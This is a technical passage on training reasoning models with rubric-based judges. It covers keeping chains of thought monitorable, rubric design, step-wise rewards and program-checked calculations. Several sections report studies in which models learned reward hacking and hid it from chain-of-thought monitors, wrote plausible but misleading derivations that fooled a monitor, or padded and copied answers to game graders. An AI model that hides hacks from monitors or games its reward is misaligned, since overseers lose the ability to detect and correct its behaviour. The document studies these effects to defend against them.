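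Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of harm from accidentally penalising the reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning as well. Over the run, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

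If the number of hacks rose in line with those solution features, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

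### Whether rewarding sound mathematics carries the same risk

OpenAI's 2025 experiment and Google's run both penalised signs of cheating. A judge that rewards correct steps in mathematics will probably have a milder effect, because a model can cheat without writing that it is cheating, but it may well need to write out a calculation to get the right answer. In that case, the easiest way to satisfy the judge is to calculate correctly. Redwood Research similarly says in its review of Anthropic's incidents that training against the chain of thought probably changes what a model tends to write more than it improves the model's ability to solve hard tasks without writing.

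The argument holds only where the model needs the text to reach its answer. Yu and colleagues found tasks where the answer hardly depended on the reasoning, and there a policy can polish the derivation without changing how it gets the answer. Such tasks may become more common. OpenAI found in November 2026 that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published as recently as March, had presented the lack of such control as reassuring.

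One experiment comes close to testing a judge of mathematics. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on hard mathematics problems with a deliberately faulty verifier, which accepted the correct answer or any negative number. Hints in the prompt encouraged the model to try negative answers. A second language model read the problem and the chain of thought, but not the answer, and gave a higher reward if the work looked like a genuine attempt.

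Rewarding the policy for looking genuine taught it to write a plausible derivation and then give a negative number. In one case, it reasoned that half of a snowball's volume would remain and then answered −50. The monitor classed this response as genuine, even though the answer contradicted the derivation. The derivation was also wrong, since the correct answer was 1/5.

An accurate verifier would have rejected −50, and a judge that also read the answer could have noticed that it didn't follow from the reasoning, so the experiment exaggerates the danger for a well-built system. It also shows why a judge's own scores are poor evidence that monitoring still works. Anwar and colleagues had another language model rate the chains of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely they contain the reasoning behind the answer. The model trained on the faulty verifier alone scored 2.1, and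 the one that was also rewarded for looking genuine scored 3.3. Yet the second model was harder to monitor, because its chains of thought gave the monitor a less accurate picture of what it would do.

A judge of mathematics can also end up penalising stated intentions. A strict judge would fail reasoning that says "I can't derive this, so I'll assume the triangle is equilateral", because it leaves a gap. The policy may respond by finding the derivation or by making the same assumption silently. None of these experiments tested how having a judge score the mathematical soundness of a separate chain of thought affects a monitor's ability to detect unrelated misbehaviour. The risk is probably lower than when a judge penalises intentions directly, but a team that relies on monitoring has little evidence that it is negligible.

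### Grading only the written solution

The simplest arrangement is to remove the chain of thought before the judge sees the rollout. The policy's instructions should require a complete written solution, including every calculation the result depends on, since the judge can't check steps that appear only in the hidden text. If a rollout has no written solution, for example because it reached the length limit, the judge's part of the reward should be zero, and the program shouldn't send the judge the whole rollout instead.

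Judging only the written solution catches solution B's wrong products if they appear there, and it gives users an explanation they can check. It can't show whether the model found the answer the way the explanation describes. Where that matters, a team can use the tests from Yu and colleagues to measure how strongly the answer depends on the chain of thought, without making the result part of the reward.

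Grading only the output doesn't fully protect the chain of thought. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning in simple artificial environments and penalised some property of the output. The property also disappeared from the chain of thought, even when it was relevant to completing the task. For example, a model penalised for mentioning in its output that it had cheated also stopped mentioning this in its reasoning.

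*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), the researchers' follow-up to the note, describes two ways this can happen. First, the same network writes the chain of thought and the output, so a habit it learns in one can spread to the other. Second, the chain of thought influences the output, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to precede innocent-looking output, rewarding the output also reinforces that reasoning. GRPO makes this easy because it assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout.

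Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that the note's results came with many caveats. The cheat was easy and probably required little or no reasoning, and each model trained on a single task, so it could learn very specific habits. A later experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model partly addressed the second caveat. The model's concealment, including concealment learned from output supervision alone, carried over to tasks outside its training. But the write-up included only the clearest examples from four runs, so it shows that the effect can spread, not how often it does.

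Spillover may also matter outside experiments. In reviewing Anthropic's incidents, Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidental exposure was not the main cause. The models sometimes reason in the output, where ordinary training applies, and don't strongly distinguish it from the chain of thought. This is a guess by outside researchers, but it suggests that a clear boundary between the two is worth keeping.

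A team using a judge for mathematics can apply the judge's part of the advantage only to tokens in the written solution, so that the judge doesn't directly reinforce the chain of thought before it. The judge can still affect the chain of thought indirectly, because the same network produces both texts. The criteria should also penalize an admitted gap no more than a concealed one. If a solution loses marks for saying "I assumed this without proof" but not for making the same assumption silently, the judge rewards concealment, and the habit may spread to the hidden reasoning.

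The accidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also show that a team needs to check what text goes into its reward. Redwood Research suggested inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward. The chance of missing a fault that affects 8% of episodes would then be 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. But the team would have only about a 1% chance of finding a fault that affects 0.01% of episodes, and would need to inspect about 30,000 inputs to raise that chance to 95%.

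An automated test works better for rare faults. The program replaces the chain of thought with one from another rollout, leaves everything else alone and computes the reward again. A change larger than the judge's normal variation means that the chain of thought is affecting the reward. Running this test on every training environment before the run starts is more useful than drawing samples at random, since a fault usually affects a whole environment. For a rough estimate of the pressure on the policy, Redwood Research proposed the measure

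d = (average reward with the chain of thought visible − average reward with it hidden) / standard deviation of rewards

with each average taken over several versions of the grader's prompt. A value near zero is reassuring only if few rewards change in either direction, because increases and decreases can cancel.

### Grading neither text

A team can also train on the verifier alone and use the judge only to measure reasoning. This suits a policy that rarely reaches correct answers through unsound reasoning, or is doing so less often as training continues. It adds no new pressure on the chain of thought or the written solution, unless the team chooses checkpoints by the judge's score for the chain of thought, which would still optimise that score, though more weakly.

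But leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee it stays honest. In the experiment with negative answers, Anwar and colleagues found misleading chains of thought and a sharp fall in the monitor's accuracy even when the faulty verifier was the only source of reward. They saw the same in a task where the policy translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward required only that the translation compile, so the policy could earn it with a trivial statement that had little to do with the original. Both tasks had planted loopholes, and an accurate verifier would remove the reason to mislead. Real verifiers also have loopholes, though their developers may not know about them.

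Other parts of the training recipe can also affect whether the chain of thought matches what the model does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them, but they learned to do so anyway. The chain of thought matched the model's behavior in a run without a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, but not in a run with one. The result deserves attention because many GRPO recipes include a KL penalty, but it rests on a comparison of two runs.

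Rewarding brevity can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to shorten its chains of thought. They measured monitorability by combining ratings for coverage and legibility into a score from 0 to 4. After 200 steps, the score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of difficult science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems. A team that penalises length to save computation is therefore shaping the chain of thought even if it doesn't use a judge.

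### Grading the chain of thought with safeguards

Some teams may still want the judge to read the chain of thought. A research model that nobody will deploy doesn't need to stay monitorable, and a team may have other ways to oversee a model it deploys. On hard problems, the written solution may also be too short to show where the reasoning went wrong. In these cases the judge should check the calculations and inferences that the final answer depends on, and ignore abandoned attempts, expressions of doubt and statements of intent. This puts training pressure on less of the chain of thought, but a judge may not follow such instructions perfectly.

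Another safeguard is to reward the chain of thought for being informative about the output. In information theory, mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Anwar and colleagues adapted it to GRPO's groups of rollouts. For each rollout, the reward is

r = (1/L) × [log P(output given its own chain of thought) − log (average P(output given each chain of thought in the group))]

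where L is the length of the output, and all probabilities come from the policy and also depend on the problem. Suppose a group has two rollouts, and the policy gives the output "120" a probability of 0.9 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, and the reward before dividing by length is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after either chain of thought, the reward is zero, because the particular reasoning made no difference to the output.

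The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't give the policy a monitor to evade. In the task with negative answers, adding this reward to the verifier and monitor rewards kept hacking from emerging. In the Lean task, it reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

The obvious way to game this reward is to copy the answer into the chain of thought. To provoke this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with prompts that described what the grader rewarded. With one of these prompts, the share of chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. Explicit attempts to exploit the grader stayed at about 1%, and they found no meaningful rise in the reward. Copying helps little if the other chains of thought in the group already lead to the same answer.

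Informative reasoning can still be wrong. Solution B's faulty products predict 120 as well as solution A's correct ones, so this objective can't replace a judge of soundness. It may also contribute little when all the rollouts agree, which is when a judge is most useful. If every chain of thought in a group leads confidently to 120, the final answer earns almost no reward, and only differences between the written solutions remain.

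*Monitorability Is Trainable* turns the method into a separate stage after ordinary training. This stage focuses on the least informative chains of thought and adds a limit on how much the output following a given chain of thought may change. The limit discourages the model from giving its words a private meaning. Applied to the model with shortened reasoning, the stage recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24%.

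The researchers also tried to repair a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on coding tests while hiding it from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37% afterwards, when it also wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest solutions. It caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a comparison model that wrote chains of thought of similar length, so extra length explains little of the gain. Because the monitor still missed most of the cheating after the repair, a team that plans to grade the chain of thought now and restore monitorability later may recover only part of what it loses.

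Any team that grades the chain of thought should also measure the silent share, the proportion of hacks that the model never mentions. To do this, the team needs a way to find hacks without reading the reasoning, such as hidden tests for code or problems with a planted loophole. The monitor that looks for mentions should have no part in the reward. With 200 hacks at each of two checkpoints, a rise from 11% to 20% is just large enough to distinguish from chance, so with smaller samples the team could detect only changes as large as Google's. A parallel run in which the judge can't see the chain of thought helps identify the cause. If the silent share rises only in the run where the judge reads the chain of thought, the team should hide the chain of thought from the judge and resume training from a checkpoint before the rise.

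## Writing criteria for reasoning steps and calculations

The criteria for judging reasoning that have the best evidence are short, specific to one problem, and worded so that a grader can point to the line that meets or breaks each one. Code should check the calculations where it can, leaving the judge to assess the plan and the logic. Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and some of the reported gains look smaller when people rather than models do the grading.

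### From one overall score to a score for each step

A team can state its standard in four forms, from the least specific to the most.

| Standard | What the judge reads for the tank problem | What the policy is rewarded with |
|---|---|---|
| General scale | "Rate the reasoning from 1 to 10" | One number |
| General dimensions | Questions that fit any problem, such as whether the reasoning is relevant and coherent | A weighted sum of a few numbers |
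| Problem rubric | Facts about this problem, such as an inflow of 180 litres | A weighted sum of several verdicts |
| Step rubric | The same facts, plus a request to name the step that each one concerns | A separate score for each step |

A general rating scale takes no work to write, but it doesn't specify what matters in a solution, so the judge may apply different criteria from one solution to the next. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics did better than ratings on such a scale.

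General dimensions make the standard more explicit without requiring separate criteria for each problem. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses three, none of which needs a reference answer. Confidence is the probability the policy assigned to its own words. For relevance, a second model ranks how well the reasoning fits the question, any supporting documents and the answer. For coherence, a reward model with 70 billion parameters rates the quality and consistency of the text.

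To test the scores, Wang and colleagues sampled several responses to each question in a benchmark of preference judgements and kept the one that scored highest. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing at random gave a correct response 67.2% of the time, and choosing by weighted score raised this to 78.6%. Choosing by coherence alone also reached 78.6%, while choosing by confidence alone reached 65.4%, slightly worse than random. With Qwen3-8B, the weighted score improved on random choice by less than one percentage point. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the large reward model, and dividing the score into dimensions added little.

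Training on these scores improved the Llama model by 8.8 points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But none of the three dimensions includes the correct value of any calculation. Solution B to the tank problem, which computes 170 − 50 = 120, could score well on all three because it stays on topic, reads smoothly and leads to its answer.

### A rubric for the tank problem

A rubric for this problem can include the two values that B gets wrong, an inflow of 180 litres and a leak of 60 litres. Four criteria cover the plan and the calculations.

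| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the leak from the inflow | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Puts the inflow at 180 litres | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Puts the leak at 60 litres | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The final number follows from the numbers and operation before it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The verifier passes both A and B, but A earns a reward of 1.0 and B earns 0.4. B still gets points for its plan and for a subtraction that is arithmetically correct, so the score also shows what kind of mistake B contains.

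The other two columns show a weakness of weighted sums. D ruins the solution by adding the leak instead of subtracting it, yet loses only two points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each criterion essential or additional. Failing one essential criterion, or only partly meeting two, reduces the whole reward to zero. If the tank rubric made the subtraction essential, D would score zero and B would keep its 0.4. Making all four criteria essential would reduce B, C and D to zero and remove the partial credit that distinguishes them.

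Splitting the score into criteria also averages out some of the judge's errors. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the variance of the total is

τ² / M, where M = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the tank rubric, M is 100/26, or about 3.8. If the judge's error on one criterion has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that errors the criteria share don't average out. For example, if a judge marks every criterion generously because the solution is fluent, adding more criteria doesn't reduce that error.

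The wording of a criterion matters as much as its weight, because narrow wording can penalise sound reasoning. Suppose a fifth solution reads: "The leak takes 60 litres, which is 5 minutes of filling. That leaves 10 minutes of filling, or 120 litres." The reasoning is sound, but it never mentions 180 litres, so a judge applying the criterion literally would take off three points. The criterion should read "puts the inflow at 180 litres, or uses an equivalent quantity correctly". This is slightly harder for the judge to apply, but the narrower wording would train the policy to use one method.

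Researchers give similar advice when they prompt models to write rubrics. Mang and colleagues require criteria to fit any valid method and to describe actions a grader can observe, and they ban words such as "rigor" and "clear thinking". Xie and colleagues ask for at most eight lines, warn against padding the list to reach eight, and exclude formatting checks. A criterion also shouldn't refer to an event in one sample, such as a mistake in step 25, because other solutions may have no step 25.

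### Training a judge to apply the rubrics

Writing rubrics by hand for thousands of problems would be slow, and calling a large commercial model on every rollout would be expensive. Mang and colleagues addressed both problems by training a small judge, the Rubric Reward Model (RRM), to apply rubrics written by a large model. They built it in three phases.

1. **Rubrics.** Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Its instructions targeted the faults that the researchers had found in correct-answer solutions, for example by requiring a check that a divisor isn't zero and a stated link between one step and the next. The prompt included a hand-written example about proving that four points form a square. Showing that all four sides are equal doesn't earn full points there, because the shape could be a rhombus. The researchers dropped any problem for which Gemini's own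 answer disagreed with the reference.
2. **Scores.** The policy and Gemini both wrote solutions, and Gemini scored them from 0 to 10 against the rubrics. The researchers then resampled the data to spread the scores more evenly. People checked 1,320 of the scores and found 12 too high and 7 too low.
3. **Training.** A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to imitate Gemini's analyses and scores. Reinforcement learning then improved its accuracy, with the reward 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score|/10. A prediction of 6 where Gemini gave 9 earned 0.7.

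One comparison used the F1 score to measure how well three methods detect solutions that reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged solutions that are unsound) with recall (the share of unsound solutions that get flagged), and a perfect score is 1. The RRM scored 0.693, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompted with a list of common faults scored about 0.55, and an existing 7-billion-parameter PRM scored about 0.38.

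The RRM did best when the researchers treated any score below 10 as a sign of unsound reasoning, though differences among the lower scores were also informative. The reasoning was unsound in 98.2% of the solutions it scored 0 and in 17.6% of those it gave a perfect 10.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the rubrics, because the RRM had trained on Gemini's scores, while the prompted model had no such training and the PRM had learned from other data. Mang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say that the natural control, having Gemini score solutions without a rubric, would cost too much. They estimate that it would take about 200 Gemini calls per problem, for 10 solutions of 20 steps each, compared with one call to write a rubric. But scoring whole solutions instead of individual steps would take only about 10 calls, and the one-call figure omits the scoring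 in phase two. A modest version of the control seems affordable, and a team with its own data could run it before paying for thousands of rubrics.

### What training on rubric scores changed

In the main experiment, the RRM's score replaced the outcome reward entirely. Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. They rewarded one copy for correct final answers and the other according to the RRM's scores, and kept the other settings the same.

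| Measure | Trained on final answers | Trained on RRM scores |
|---|---|---|
| Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct answers in the human-graded sample | 403 | 457 |
| Unsound solutions among those correct answers | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Miracle Steps, counted by Gemini | 175 | 50 |
| Missing checks of conditions, counted by Gemini | 232 | 113 |
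| Errors that don't affect the answer, counted by Gemini | 67 | 118 |

On AIME 2024's 30 problems, Verified Pass@1024, which counts only attempts with sound reasoning, rose from about 8 problems to about 19. The measure is sensitive to rare mistakes by the grader, Gemini, because one wrongly approved solution is enough for a problem to count. If Gemini approved 1% of unsound solutions, a problem with 100 correct answers reached through unsound reasoning would have a 63% chance of counting as soundly solved.

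Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the judge and then graded the result, so the policy might have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly even when their reasoning is unsound. The human labels show little sign of this. Gemini's grades matched them on 88.4% of the correct solutions from the rubric-trained policy and 87.9% of those from the other policy. Gemini wrongly approved 1 of the 153 unsound solutions from the rubric-trained policy and 8 of the 152 from the other.

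The same labels show a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest. The rubric-trained policy produced clearly more correct answers with sound reasoning (304 compared with 251), but about as many with unsound reasoning. The unsound share of correct answers fell by about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points even if every solution is treated as independent. On this sample, the rubric reward mainly made the policy solve more problems, and there is only weak evidence that it made a given correct answer more trustworthy.

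The 71% drop in Miracle Steps is based on Gemini's classification and excludes every response to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, since the rubric couldn't have corrected those. If the rubric-trained policy earned perfect scores more often, the count would have excluded more of its remaining faults. The drop is large enough that some of it is probably real, but a team shouldn't expect human graders to find a 71% drop.

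Harmless errors became more common, and one pair of solutions suggests that added checks may be a reason. The problem describes a transformation of a point, gives the position after six applications and asks where the point started. The policy trained on final answers confused the transformation's three parts with three full applications, so it undid two applications instead of six. It still got the right answer because applying the transformation twice returns every point to its original position. The rubric-trained policy proved that fact and used it correctly, but when it then checked its answer, it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). A strict grader faults both solutions, although only the first has a broken argument. A rubric that weighs all errors equally would miss this improvement and could teach the policy to stop checking its work.

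### Whether the longer solutions are padding

The rubric-trained policy also wrote longer solutions. A judge may reward length for its own sake, so this could be reward hacking. Mang and colleagues argue that it isn't, because longer responses are less likely to be verified as correct (a correlation of −0.24).

The correlation doesn't support that conclusion. Padding increases the reward if it raises the judge's score, whether or not the solution is correct, so the relevant relationship is between length and the RRM's score. If a policy padded its failures, its longer responses would also be correct less often.

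Differences between problems can produce the negative correlation too. Suppose the policy writes two correct solutions to an easy problem, of 300 and 500 words, and two wrong ones to a hard problem, of 900 and 1,100 words. Across all four responses, longer ones are wrong more often. The judge gives the easy solutions 6 and 8 points and the hard ones 3 and 5. The policy learns from comparisons within each problem, where the response with 200 more words gets two more points even though both are correct or both are wrong.

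The 53 additional sound answers in the human-graded sample are better evidence, since padding alone wouldn't produce them. They show that the policy learned something useful, though it may have learned to pad as well. One way to test directly whether the RRM rewards padding is to add restatements and redundant checks to finished solutions and see whether its score rises. Another is to compare its scores for long and short solutions to the same problem when human graders consider the solutions equally sound.

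### Attaching criteria to single steps

A problem rubric still gives the whole solution one score. In B, the subtraction is correct and both products are wrong, but all three calculations receive the same reward of 0.4. *Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards* (SRaR), which Xie and colleagues introduced, gives each step its own score.

Their rubrics have three types of item. SUGGEST items describe steps that a standard solution needs, PITFALL items describe common mistakes, and BONUS items describe especially good approaches. In one of their problems, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). The SUGGEST items include multiplying the two equations and expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy). The PITFALL is forgetting the 2, and the BONUS is for finding the answer without solving for x or y separately.

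GPT-5 solved each problem several times, and its solutions were sorted into right and wrong by checking them against the reference answer. GPT-5 then compared the two groups to write the rubric items. The resulting rubrics cover 16,560 problems and contain an average of 4.6 SUGGEST, 1.3 PITFALL and 0.7 BONUS items.

During training, the policy has to divide its solution into numbered steps. For every item, the judge reports whether it applies and which step it concerns. All SUGGEST items share a budget of 0.8, so a rubric with four of them pays 0.2 for each. PITFALL items share a penalty of 1.0, and BONUS items share a reward of 1.0. Adding up the items for step k of rollout i gives d(k, i), which SRaR compares with the same step number in the other rollouts:

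step score = (d(k, i) − mean of d for step k) / (standard deviation of d for step k)

Every token in the step gets this score on top of the rollout's usual advantage from the verifier. (Normalising the two rewards separately has its own advantages, which belong with the methods for combining them.)

Suppose the group contains only A and B, each written as three steps: inflow, leak and subtraction. The first three criteria of the tank rubric are SUGGEST items worth about 0.27 each.

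| Step | A's items | B's items | A's step score | B's step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: inflow | 0.27 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 2: leak | 0.27 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 3: subtraction | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

Both answers are right, so the verifier doesn't distinguish between them. Training reinforces A's products, discourages B's and leaves the subtraction unchanged, which is the correction the policy needs.

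SRaR raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks more than training with the same rubrics but only one score per solution. The first group of rows below gives the main comparison, and the rest give results from changing one part of SRaR at a time.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| DAPO, final answers only | 67.3% |
| Rubrics, one score per solution | 69.0% |
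| SRaR | 72.5% |
| SRaR, SUGGEST items only | 71.4% |
| SRaR, PITFALL items only | 72.0% |
| SRaR, BONUS items only | 70.9% |
| SRaR, outcome and rubric merged before normalising | 72.1% |
| SRaR, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge | 70.9% |
| SRaR, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge | 71.0% |
| SRaR without normalisation per step | 56.8% |

Normalisation per step matters most. It ensures that an item every rollout satisfies in the same step contributes nothing. Without it, such an item still earns a positive reward, and the policy learned to put its whole solution, sometimes thousands of tokens, into Step 1, which then received all the credit.

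In the PITFALL result, little more than one item per problem gave almost the full benefit, so a team short of time could begin by listing the most common mistake for each problem. The small differences between item types are weak evidence that one type is better, because changing the judge alone moved the average by more than 1.5 points.

The advantage also varied by model and subject. With a 32-billion-parameter model, SRaR beat a single score per solution by 2.8 points on average, but nearly all of the gain came from two benchmarks on which each problem was attempted once. On the other four, the gain was under one point. In programming, SRaR was 1.9 points better than DAPO on one benchmark, roughly equal on two and 0.7 points worse on another. A rubric may add less in programming because the verifier already runs tests.

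Xie and colleagues also report that looping, in which the model keeps revising its response without finishing, occurred in 26.5% of responses with SRaR, compared with 48.1% with one rubric score per solution. Their definition of looping includes repeated paragraphs and headings as well as frequent self-correction, and the untrained model looped even more often, in 56.8% of responses. Self-correction phrases, a clearer measure of the rubrics' effect, rose from 0.9 per response before training to 25.4 with one score per solution and 14.8 with SRaR, so scoring steps separately limited the increase but didn't prevent it.

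SRaR matches steps by number, not by content, which causes a problem that the A and B example doesn't show. Suppose another correct solution, E, puts both products in Step 1 and the subtraction in Step 2. E's first step earns 0.53 and A's earns 0.27, so E's gets a step score of +1 and A's gets −1, although neither contains an error. The second steps tie, and A's third step has no counterpart in E. In this case, packing several operations into one step inflates the reward as well as making it coarser, whereas Xie and colleagues argue that it only makes the reward coarser. The policy didn't collapse into a single step in their full method, so the effect may be small in larger groups. A team could avoid it by comparing scores for the same item across rollouts, wherever the item appears.

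Assigning items to steps introduces errors. When the judge and human annotators both assigned an item to a particular step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. If an item is assigned to the wrong step, training reinforces or discourages the wrong lines. This mistake can't occur when the whole solution gets one score.

### Letting code check the calculations

Two of the four tank criteria depend on whether a number is right, which a program can check more reliably than a judge can. The difficulty is finding the number in ordinary prose and identifying what it stands for. RLR3, Yu, Wang and colleagues' method for training models that answer questions about images, therefore divides the work between a program and a judge, and handles each criterion in one of two ways.

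- If the criterion has a checkable value, a language model extracts that value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. The program can compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image.
- If the criterion needs interpretation, a language model acts as the judge and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

For the tank problem, the extractor would receive the question, the solution and the instruction "find the amount of water that flowed in". It should return 170 for solution B, and the program would then compare that value with 180. RLR3 doesn't show the extractor the target value, because an extractor given 180 may report 180 whatever the solution contains. It also hides the image from both models, so they can't work out the answer themselves and credit the response with it.

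The extractor has to return a value, not an opinion. If it returned "true" for "the solution calculates the inflow correctly", and the program then checked for "true", the criterion would look objective but depend entirely on a model's judgement. RLR3 excludes such criteria. Even so, about 61% of the criteria in its grading model's training data were checkable.

To see what the program adds, the researchers created 1,000 faulty responses and counted how often the grading model gave undeserved credit.

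| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Wrong credit, no final answer | Wrong credit, adversarial response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Targets and image visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program, model judges everything | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

All three methods look equally good on ordinary responses. They differ modestly on responses designed to fool the grader, the kind a policy may discover during training. A deterministic test can still give wrong credit on these responses, because the program that runs last can't correct a wrong extraction. On adversarial responses, RLR3 gave wrong credit on 21.4% of the criteria it checked by extraction and 13.7% of those it judged. The two routes handle different criteria, so these rates don't show that extraction is worse.

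Training with RLR3 raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score over 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the dataset. Ordinary RLVR reached 76.4 to 77.4. RLR3 also adds criteria and partial credit, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much the program itself contributed. All the tasks involved images, and nobody has yet published the same comparison for written mathematics.

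Steps in logic problems can be checked more strictly than by comparing values. *Rubric as Reward* (not the similarly titled paper by Gunjal and colleagues) describes a rubric with five criteria for these problems. Programs check the answer, the format and the validity of each step, while the use of the premises and the completeness of the reasoning require judgement. The validity check uses Z3, a solver that determines whether logical statements can all be true together. Such a solver can check a deduction by testing the premises together with the opposite of the conclusion. If they can't all be true, the conclusion follows. For example, "every pump leaks", "this is a pump" and "this doesn't leak" can't all be true, so "this leaks" follows from the first two.

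A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the machine-checked criteria got 51.8% of 166 hard problems right, 6.6 points more than the baseline. The difference is about 11 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Keeping the checks as separate criteria also worked better than merging them into one signal.

After training, models did better on the checkable criteria but worse on those requiring judgement. Models with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in how completely they reasoned. A team that lets code check the calculations should therefore keep scoring the plan and the completeness of the argument, even if it doesn't reward them.

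Which test suits a calculation depends on what the solution claims.

| Claim in the solution | Test by program | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 170 | Evaluate both sides | Whether this is the right product to calculate |
| The inflow is 170 litres | Extract the value and compare it with 180 | A valid method that never uses this quantity |
| One formula equals another | Simplify the difference, or substitute several numbers | A condition such as x ≠ 0 |
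| A conclusion follows from stated premises | Translate them into logic and run a solver | A translation that changes the meaning |

The first two tests are easy to confuse. If B writes out "12 × 15 = 170", checking the arithmetic exposes the error. If it writes only "170 − 50 = 120", the arithmetic is correct, and only a comparison with the known inflow catches the mistake. The third row matters because missing conditions were the most common fault among the unsound solutions that Mang and colleagues classified, and substituting numbers usually won't catch them. A judge is still needed for those faults, the choice of plan, and the claim to have covered every case.

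### Rubrics that the policy writes for itself

Both the RRM and SRaR depend on a stronger model to write the rubrics. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the model being trained write its own. In this method, called RLCER, the model attempts a problem eight times, then reads its attempts and proposes criteria for planning, self-checking, clarity, focus and anything specific to the question. A separate 4-billion-parameter model judges which attempts meet each criterion.

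RLCER keeps a criterion only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer across the eight attempts. At least one attempt must meet the criterion and at least one must fail it. The policy also earns a reward for the proportion of its proposed criteria that are kept, which discourages it from proposing criteria that are too easy to distinguish between attempts.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, adding these rubrics to the outcome reward raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 34.8% to 37.5% and scores on five of the six other benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Accuracy on the sixth, a set of medical questions, fell by 1.8 points. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the gains were mostly smaller. Sheng and colleagues also trained a model on the rubric scores alone, and it kept improving, while one trained on random scores didn't. They describe this as learning without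 outcome rewards, but they still used the reference answers to choose which criteria to keep.

Eight attempts per problem are too few to filter out worthless criteria reliably. Suppose four of the eight are correct, and a random four meet a worthless criterion. The criterion passes the threshold if at least three of the four that meet it are correct, which has a probability of 17/70, or about 24%. More attempts per problem, or a higher threshold, would remove more of these criteria.

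The filter has a more serious drawback for a team concerned about unsound correct answers, because it can discard the criteria that expose them. Of the four tank solutions, A and B have the right answer, but A, C and D meet the criterion "puts the inflow at 180 litres" and B doesn't. The criterion's correlation with correctness is −0.58, so RLCER would discard it even though it identifies B's error. RLCER would keep "subtracts the leak from the inflow", which B meets and which has a correlation of +0.58. When every attempt is correct, correctness doesn't vary, so no criterion passes the filter and the rubric can't help separate attempts that the verifier also scores the same.

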